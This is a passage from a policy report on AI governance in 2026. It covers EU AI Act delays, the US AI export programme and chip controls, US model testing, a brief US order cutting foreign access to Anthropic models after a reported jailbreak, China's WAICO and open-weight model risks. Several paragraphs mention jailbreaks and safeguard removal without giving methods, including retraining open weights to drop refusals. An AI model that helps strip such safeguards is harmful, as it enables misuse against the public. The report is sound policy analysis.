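Both explanations are probably true. The standards were missing, and the desire to compete made the Commission more willing to delay the rules because of this. But the missing standards justify postponing only some of the requirements. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, or to name the person who can overrule it. Lawmakers could have kept such duties on the original timetable and delayed only the requirements that engineers did not yet know how to meet.

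The delay will also have effects after it ends, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A recruitment system first sold in autumn 2027 can therefore stay exempt for years, whereas the original dates would have required it to comply from the first day of sale. This gives companies an incentive to release products shortly before the deadline and then avoid major changes.

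AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* points out that the Act kept its basic approach. Other laws still apply in the meantime, so a rejected applicant can use European discrimination and data protection law. But the applicant usually has to suspect unfair treatment first, and companies do not yet have to provide the documentation and logs that could prove it.

### Advice without powers and duties without a start date

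In December 2026, neither India's safety institute nor the AI Act's high-risk duties could stop a company from selling a biased recruitment system. The European duties still have more influence on what companies do next, because a developer planning a European product for 2028 knows what documents it will need and what fine it risks, and so has reason to record its training data now. An Indian developer can only guess what a future law might require, and faces no penalty for ignoring the institute's advice.

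That influence depends on companies believing the new dates will hold. They have already won one delay, so they may hope for another and put off the work. The fixed dates help because the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless the Commission, Parliament and the member states agree on another amendment. The last one took eight months and public votes. In India, the ministry can strengthen the institute or neglect it without asking parliament, so progress could be quicker but would be easier to reverse.

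More money could fix part of the problem in both places. If India raised the safety share of the Mission's budget from 0.2% to 2%, the institute could afford permanent testers. In Europe, experts lent by companies and universities do much of the drafting on the standards committees. A small part of the Apply AI budget could pay for more of their time and for free test tools for small firms. The adoption programme would then help companies meet the safety duties on time, and the EU would find it harder to postpone the next deadline for lack of standards.

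The European dates also matter outside Europe, because the Act covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. From December 2027, an Indian firm that sells recruitment software in both India and the EU will have to document it for its European customers but not for its Indian ones. India's ministry could ask for the same documentation before it buys or subsidises the product, at almost no extra cost to the firm. Many firms will not have this documentation until the European duties begin.

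## The United States as exporter and restrictor of AI

India and the EU make rules mainly for AI sold in their own markets. American decisions affect many more countries, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and build most of the frontier models that the rest of the world uses. Since 2025 the US government has helped these companies sell abroad while restricting who may buy from them. The Department of Commerce handles both jobs. Its International Trade Administration promotes AI exports, and its Bureau of Industry and Security controls them. The department's standards agency, NIST, also runs the national centre that tests AI models.

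In the autumn of 2026, these agencies began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the whole federal government has adopted the new term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. The American AI Exports Program therefore became the American SI Exports Program, but it promotes the same technology.

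### What an export package contains

President Trump created the programme by executive order on 23 July 2025. The order, White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets the aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The programme does this through "full-stack" packages, each of which contains everything a customer needs for a working AI system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

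1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security measures that protect the models and the systems around them;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or public administration.

Consortia of companies propose the packages, and an American company with experience abroad must lead each consortium. Foreign companies may join, but American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of any company that owns the model. Companies from "countries of concern", such as China, may not take part, even as subcontractors or local partners. A consortium can't build its package around a Chinese open-weight model.

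One exception could help countries that have their own AI companies. A foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its home country, if the US government decides this serves American interests. For example, the Indian developer Sarvam AI could in principle provide the model for a package in India, but not for one in Kenya.

A consortium may include capacity-building, such as training, in its proposal, but it must name the foreign competitors in its target market and explain how the sale would advance American interests. Its case is generally stronger if the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The programme therefore favours places where China is competing for the sale, which are not always those with the greatest need.

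### Finance and the first 33 packages

The programme has no development fund. Commerce gives the packages it selects priority for introductions to foreign governments, reviews of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. Companies can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance or feasibility studies. The main sources are the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, and the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to support private investment in developing countries. Each lender applies its own rules and can refuse. Foreign governments that borrow to buy a package must repay the loan, a serious obstacle for those already deep in debt.

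In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the program's rollout. Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November, Commerce selected 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

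Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the consortia. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system. It combines Informatica's data management software with AI agents that use models from Salesforce or other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A foreign tax office might use the package to answer taxpayers' questions.

American diplomats will offer the selected packages to foreign buyers from what Stan calls a "menu", and the buyers may choose none of them. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and do not need to offer all five layers. It may suit poorer countries better, since a ministry that already rents cloud services might want only a crop-disease application.

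Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Microsoft had already announced large investments in the Global South, so official backing for its packages may change little, but it could matter more for a smaller company without offices or political contacts abroad.

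### Security conditions for buyers

The export programme places most of its conditions on sellers, but buyers of advanced chips also have to accept conditions, through export licences or agreements between governments. On 23 November, the day of the Bridgetown summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out one such agreement. Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. The total is nearly eight times the number of chips that the IndiaAI Mission offers to researchers and start-ups in India, a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

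The published conditions mostly protect the technology from theft and from use by American rivals.

| Condition | Where it applies | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Qatar deal | Theft or smuggling of chips |
| Limits on remote access | Qatar deal, November chip rule | Restricted companies renting chips from abroad |
| Checks on customers' identity and ownership | Qatar deal, November chip rule | Hidden users |
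| No partners from countries of concern | Export packages | Foreign control or spying |
| Stated privacy and cybersecurity measures | Export packages | Hacking and data leaks |

None of the conditions in the table requires a test of whether a model gives dangerous help, follows its operators' instructions or works safely in the buyer's language, so a package could meet them all and still give patients bad medical advice in Kiswahili. A good cybersecurity layer could include defences against jailbreaking, but the call for proposals doesn't require a consortium to show that they work.

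The chip rule came out on 15 November, the day before Commerce selected the 33 consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places new restrictions on data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. China is the main target. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

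Companies headquartered in the United States do not need that licence for the five countries if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, since American regulators have more power over American companies. It also pushes countries towards renting AI from foreign suppliers, which many governments in the Global South are trying to avoid.

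The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new policy as a way to promote American technology for legitimate business while keeping sensitive technology from adversaries.

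### The centre that tests American models

The US AI Safety Institute, founded by the Biden administration in November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to its NIST page, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it tests models for national security risks, especially help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models and works with industry on voluntary standards.

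Another of the centre's duties is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said the centre's areas of focus include shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. The centre must therefore both look for dangers in American models and help them succeed abroad.

The centre has no documented formal link with the export programme. Commerce chooses the packages in consultation with the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The call for proposals does not list the centre as a reviewer, and NIST's list of the centre's duties does not include the programme. The nearest connection is that reviewers consider whether a package follows American cybersecurity standards, some of which NIST wrote.

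The missing link matters because the centre has information that foreign buyers need. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Developers often turn off some of a model's safeguards for these tests so that evaluators can see what it can do. A model in an export package may well have been tested this way, but the centre shares results with developers in confidence. Commerce could ask the centre to attach a one-page summary of the test results to each package.

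The centre is poorly placed to take on more work now. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

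The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim seems too broad, since NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The gap in reports on American models matters more to a foreign buyer. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

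### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, so its contents are known mainly from Anthropic's statement and lawyers' analyses (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

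The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce can send one without first making a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the models. The law firm calls this use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

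Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. There was no warning or transition period, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model for hundreds of millions of people. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, as saying that allied governments relied on Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their computer systems.

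The government cited national security. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company argued that this did not justify a recall because the jailbreak was narrow and the risks were no different from those of models already on the market. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the government's evidence. A jailbreak that unlocked strong hacking skills would justify acting quickly, but nationality was a poor way to decide who lost access, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The government most likely turned to export law because it had no general power to recall a dangerous model.

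Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were major American companies and government agencies, and their foreign employees could use the model too, so allied governments had to wait longer than American companies. Commerce ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*).

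Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Because the order is secret, other developers and foreign governments cannot tell what kind of jailbreak would bring a ban or which safeguards would end one.

### Pax Silica and the G20

The State Department runs a separate effort called Pax Silica, which began in December 2025. It brings together countries that supply the AI industry with inputs such as minerals, chips, energy and investment, so that they depend less on China. Its founding text is a political declaration, not a treaty. Early participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, and India joined during the New Delhi summit.

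In June 2026, the United States announced initiatives to expand the Pax Silica consortium, and the under secretary of state for economic affairs promoted a shared international commitment on the future of AI (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

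Pax Silica is mainly about security of supply. It might help a member get chips during a shortage, but it doesn't test the models that run on them. A small, poor country without minerals, factories or capital has less to offer the group, and so has a weaker claim to join.

The United States also chaired the G20 in 2026, and the group's innovation ministers issued a statement that September. The G20 includes China, Brazil and Indonesia as well as American allies, so it can reach governments outside Pax Silica. But G20 ministerial statements do not bind members, so this one created no duty to test AI models or keep supplying them.

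### Whether buyers can rely on American AI

The administration argues that partners gain more from American technology than from global rules. In the International Trade Administration's announcement of the call for proposals, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that American industry would deliver "secure, scalable AI systems to trusted partners". The same position underlies the American rejection of global governance in New Delhi, and there is a reasonable case for it. A hospital can start using a good product long before 193 governments agree on a standard, and a contract can fit local needs better than a treaty. Voluntary cooperation has also produced safety work, since companies have given American evaluators unreleased models that they might not give to an international inspectorate.

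Foreign governments saw the weakness of this arrangement in June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the loss of Mythos and Fable showed the danger of relying too much on certain models, and that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ball told Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to withdraw the best American models abruptly showed that its decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the order also strengthened foreign governments' existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", or control over the AI they depend on.

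Ball was too pessimistic about the programme itself, which selected its first packages five months later. The effect on buyers is harder to judge. The EU launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. No one has yet shown that the 18 days led any government to cancel an American contract.

Independence also costs money. Local AI can cost 10% to 30% more, according to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey cited in The Daily Star's opinion column *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*. An 18-day outage is about 5% of a year. Even if one happened every year, paying 10% extra to avoid it would break even only if each lost day cost the government about twice the daily price of the service. At 30% extra, each lost day would have to cost about six times that price. A tax office that can answer letters a little late should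 probably buy the cheaper service. For a team defending a country's banks or power grid, a lost day might cost far more, which would be a good reason to pay for an alternative.

The June order also affected only two of the newest frontier models. A clinic using an older or smaller model would have been unaffected, and the UN scientific panel has found that many useful projects in health and farming do not need a frontier model. The immediate loss was therefore small for most development initiatives. But the government showed that it could withdraw a model from every foreign user overnight, and the export programme's published terms do not protect buyers from the same treatment.

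The administration's preference for voluntary arrangements adds to this risk, because a partner has no agreed rule to appeal to when Washington changes its mind. Commerce could reduce the risk without accepting a global regulator by publishing the criteria for withdrawing a model and requiring each export package to include a tested backup that stays available during a ban. A long notice period before a withdrawal would not always be safe, since criminals could use a serious jailbreak in the meantime.

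## China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The American order of June 2026 gave foreign buyers a reason to look for models that no government could switch off. Chinese companies offer many such models, with open weights. In July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose aims include development and safety. Its published plans cover development in much more detail than safety.

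### Development and security in Chinese policy

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The Chinese text of its opening, in the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), calls on countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. The official English version uses "security", while the World Internet Conference describes the same principle as balancing development and safety.

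The Chinese term covers much of what other governments call AI safety, but it also covers political order. The initiative supports testing based on a system's level of risk, protection of personal data, human control, and action against misuse by terrorists and criminals. It also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot could therefore fail a Chinese assessment because of a political answer that would be lawful in Brazil.

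"Development" here means both economic development and the building of AI. The initiative gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats use for sanctions and similar restrictions. The principle is partly an argument against American export controls, as was China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building.

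The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. The text published by Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Most of its 13 points concern innovation, infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. One is about safety and proposes risk assessments, shared information about threats and joint emergency responses. The plan is more practical than the initiative on both development and safety, but neither document is binding.

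China has binding AI rules at home. Many public chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch, and providers must label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply if a hospital in Ethiopia downloads a Chinese model and runs it for its own patients.

### The agreement signed in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its mandate is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to Caixin Global, WAICO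 follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The first signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This gave WAICO at least 13 African signatories, one more than the New Delhi summit declaration had. By November it had 38 founding members, about a fifth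 of the UN's membership.

WAICO had founding members well before it was operating. Signatories still had to approve the agreement after signing it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry said China was the first country to approve it. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti.ru (2026) reports. Between the two approvals, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it running, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

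The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that the agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership. But neither that report nor the foreign ministry's summary explains how members vote, who pays, or how many countries must approve the agreement before it takes effect. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, also noted in August that little was known about WAICO's operations and funding (*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, 2026).

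The funding rules will strongly affect who controls the organisation. CCTV reports that members will treat one another as sovereign equals. But if China pays for most of the staff and projects, an equal vote may give a poorer member little influence, because China could decline to fund a project it disliked. Compulsory contributions on a fixed scale, like those for the IAEA's regular budget, would give the staff more independence.

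### Safety aims without published duties

The official descriptions of WAICO include safety among its goals but mention no safety obligations, such as a duty to test a model, report an incident or hold back a dangerous release. Kazakhstan published a draft agreement under which members would cooperate on governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only (Elgeldina, in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*). *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026), by Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, lists joint risk management and trustworthy AI as goals. The functions it describes are matching the supply of AI with demand, building skills, aligning standards and supporting open-source AI.

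CCTV's report sets out three priorities for WAICO. WAICO will help developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will connect countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governance, including the Global Digital Compact. Membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That promise makes WAICO easy to join, but a member could cite it against almost any proposal for compulsory tests.

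*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a more ambitious account of WAICO from a Chinese research institute. According to the institute, WAICO has a role in classifying the risks of large models, detecting deepfakes and responding to cross-border AI attacks, and has a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure. The official descriptions mention neither the fund nor these safety tasks, so both are better read as proposals for now.

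Standards are the most likely route to practical safety work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists technical standards and interoperability among WAICO's main functions. Members could use that work to agree on compatible incident reports, for instance, as Costa Rica proposed at the UN. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for large models, according to Brookings. That initiative is separate from WAICO, but its tests could be useful to WAICO's members.

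### Training places and weather warnings

At the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, Xi announced that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places for AI training over five years, according to Caixin Global. China will also set up centres for AI applications with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and introduce an AI weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries.

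The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if China divided them equally among about 130 developing countries. That is far too few to train a national workforce, but it could make a difference to a small regulator. The pledge doesn't reserve any places for learning how to test models, but a country that sent two people a year to learn this would have ten testers after five years if none left for better-paid jobs.

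Mazu could bring benefits sooner, since a few hours' notice of a cyclone can save many lives. It would also need its own safety checks. A system trained mostly on data from well-monitored regions may miss storms in areas with few weather stations, and repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore its warnings. Before relying on Mazu, a national weather service could run it alongside its existing forecasts for a season and compare both with the actual weather.

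It is hard to attribute much of this to WAICO. Blablová describes the organisation as mostly a container for activities that China was already doing with individual countries. Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, quotes the technology analyst Kyle Chan as writing that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance". This may be too harsh for an organisation that has barely started, but the pledges so far are for places, centres and installations that China could have provided without a treaty.

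### What happens after an open release

Open-weight models are probably the most valuable thing China supplies to other countries' AI programmes. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download and adapt capable models. In Shanghai, Xi urged countries to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source. Caixin Global reports that Guterres praised the Chinese releases but also called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability.

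Engineers can copy an open-weight model to their own server and run it without any connection to the developer. The developer therefore has much less control over it than over a model it hosts itself.

| Situation | Model on the supplier's servers | Open-weight model on the user's servers |
|---|---|---|
| A government bans exports | Foreign users can lose access at once | Existing copies keep working |
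| The developer fixes a safety fault | Everyone can get the fix overnight | Each user must install the new version |
| Somebody misuses the model | The supplier can see it and close the account | The developer sees nothing |
| A user wants to remove the safeguards | The user has to trick the model | The user can retrain the model |

The issue in the second row causes the most trouble for careful users. Suppose researchers discover a prompt that makes a model help with attacks on water systems. The developer can train and publish a safer version, but every user must hear about it, download it and test it. A ministry that had adapted the old version to Amharic would usually have to repeat that work on the new one. Some users will delay updating, and criminals will deliberately keep the old version.

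A developer's best chance to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when it can test for dangerous capabilities, improve the safeguards or keep the most dangerous version on its own servers. This is especially important for Chinese models because, according to Blablová, studies have found some leading ones easier to jailbreak than comparable Western frontier models. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging more rigorous testing. WAICO could also keep a list of the public bodies that run each model, so that developers know whom to warn about a serious fault.

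The freedom to alter a model also has benefits. Capelouto quotes the China analyst Samm Sacks, who points out that users can change the content restrictions in Chinese models because the weights are open. A university in Jakarta could retrain one to discuss subjects censored in China. But a developer cannot allow that change while preventing somebody else from using the same technique to remove a model's refusal to help with malware.

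Free models also cost money to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and so needs a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $3 an hour per chip, such a server would cost about $210,000 a year, which a health ministry might afford but a rural clinic could not. Many smaller users will therefore rent access from a hosting company. The company can cut them off, much as Anthropic did, but they can move the same model to another host.

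Access to future models is less secure than access to those already released. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that open weights help Chinese companies win users from expensive American rivals but keep those companies from charging much. Without profits, some may eventually stop giving away their best models. A country that had built its services on them would keep its existing copies but might have to look elsewhere for improvements.

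### Demand from members and fears of dependence

WAICO responds to a complaint about exclusion that the main Western-led groups have done little to resolve. The international network of safety institutes has one African member, and Pax Silica is designed for countries with something to contribute to the AI supply chain. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI and that every state should have a chance to build its own infrastructure and institutions, according to the presidential website, Akorda. Belarus's communications minister was more diplomatic, citing the opportunity to shape the international agenda and take part in joint projects.

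Other leaders at the Shanghai conference also wanted practical help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted countries to use AI against online fraud and human trafficking, and to stop criminals from using it to commit these crimes. Anutin's request concerns safety as much as development, and an organisation that matches suppliers with buyers could help to meet it.

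Michael Caster, of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, sees WAICO as a way for China to spread its model of digital governance, which gives states control over information with little regard for human rights law. Caster argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can succeed without replacing the UN or any other forum. By training officials, setting standards and building networks, it can gradually change what governments accept as good practice, and its members can then promote that practice elsewhere.

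Capelouto reports that Chinese companies have already helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries adopted. The broad meaning of *anquan* makes the concern more serious for AI. If WAICO combined resistance to hacking and political obedience in a single model safety score, a buyer could not tell which had improved. Publishing separate scores would let a member use the technical test and ignore the political one.

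A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's offers of partnership give way to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes technological barriers and does not consider AI the exclusive domain of any one major country.

The American charge fits some kinds of Chinese help better than others. A country that borrows from China to build a data centre and relies on a Chinese company to maintain it may find it very hard to change supplier. Downloading a Chinese model makes a country much less dependent on China than using an American model available only over the internet would make it on the United States. But the country still inherits the developer's choices, which it cannot fully inspect because many Chinese developers do not disclose their training data. Capelouto gives the example of an economic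 agency studying semiconductor policy with an assistant based on DeepSeek, which might present Beijing's view of Taiwan as neutral fact.

Some members already have reservations. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI and that China was catching up. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Mwasaga is developing a national AI system that local start-ups can build on with American or Chinese models. Cameroon, a founding member of WAICO, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Both governments seem to regard WAICO as an additional source of help rather than a reason to give up other suppliers.

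### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in working with both powers. It joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026, one of ten new partners that brought the group to 24 signatories, according to Brookings. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed the US-led AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes it as a joint statement that favours "pro-innovation regulation" and support for start-ups. About three weeks after that signing, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

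Kazakhstan said it joined WAICO to gain access to other countries' experience, build capacity and narrow the technological gap. Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Kazakhstan can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding and, according to CCTV, WAICO's members remain free to cooperate with others.

Combining American and Chinese technology in one project is harder. A Kazakh data centre with a Chinese partner could not be part of an American export package, because the programme excludes Chinese companies even as subcontractors.

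## Proposals to make access to AI depend on safety commitments

Some proposals would offer countries AI technology, or money earned from it, in return for safety commitments. None has become a treaty. The nearest existing arrangements, such as the American chip deal with Qatar, mostly protect the technology from theft. One difficulty for the proposals is that a country that can get AI from both the United States and China, as Kazakhstan can, has less reason to accept conditions from either.

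### What countries could share, and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three motives for benefit sharing. The first is to speed up growth and improve services in poorer countries. The second is to support technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, as states with frontier developers may want allies, export markets or safer behaviour abroad.

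Conditional access mainly serves the geopolitical motive. If only compliant countries can have the technology, each government has a reason to take precautions itself rather than leave them to others. Dennis and colleagues add that a state has less reason to rush into a risky AI programme of its own if it trusts that it will share in the gains. Sharing technology could also have the opposite effect, by bringing a lagging state close enough to the leaders to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

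A supplier that wants influence needs to be able to end its help easily, which makes that help unsuitable for a country that wants self-determination and so needs help nobody can take away.

| Kind of sharing | Examples | Main advantage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Compute, data, training for engineers, details of training methods | Countries can build systems for local needs | Someone may build a dangerous system |
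| Access to AI systems | Subsidised subscriptions, cheaper use over the internet, open-weight models | Countries avoid the cost of development | Misuse, and dependence on a supplier |
| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits, aid funded by taxes, a global fund | Recipients can buy what they need most | Donors may not pay, and officials may waste the money |

Any one resource is of little use without the others. A country with chips also needs engineers, who may leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Giving a country access to finished systems saves it the cost of development, but someone still has to pay to use them. In January 2025, ChatGPT subscriptions cost $20 a month worldwide, and a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income per person in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there,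 as Netflix and Microsoft do for some products, though users elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Even a free subscription wouldn't help people without internet access, and only 37% of Sub-Saharan Africa's population used the internet in 2023.

Money is the most flexible benefit, but donors often fail to deliver it. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. Poorer countries have good reason to doubt such promises, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

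In a conditional deal, it matters a lot whether the supplier can stop the benefit after a breach. A supplier can close an online account or withhold the next payment. It can't take back an engineer's training or a downloaded model, and it would struggle to recover chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a related distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A subsidised hospital chatbot is clearly a benefit, while a large cluster of chips could run chatbots for many hospitals but could also strengthen an army.

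### The Oxford framework

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing without any reference to safety. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, make safety part of the definition: for them, benefit sharing is the fair distribution of AI's gains, and of access to them, under conditions of safety. Their framework, published in Oxford in December 2025, has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It covers four steps:

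1. Identify what stands in the way of fair AI governance.
2. Clarify what benefit sharing means.
3. Work out what a developing country needs before it can use the help.
4. Set out specific mechanisms for sharing.

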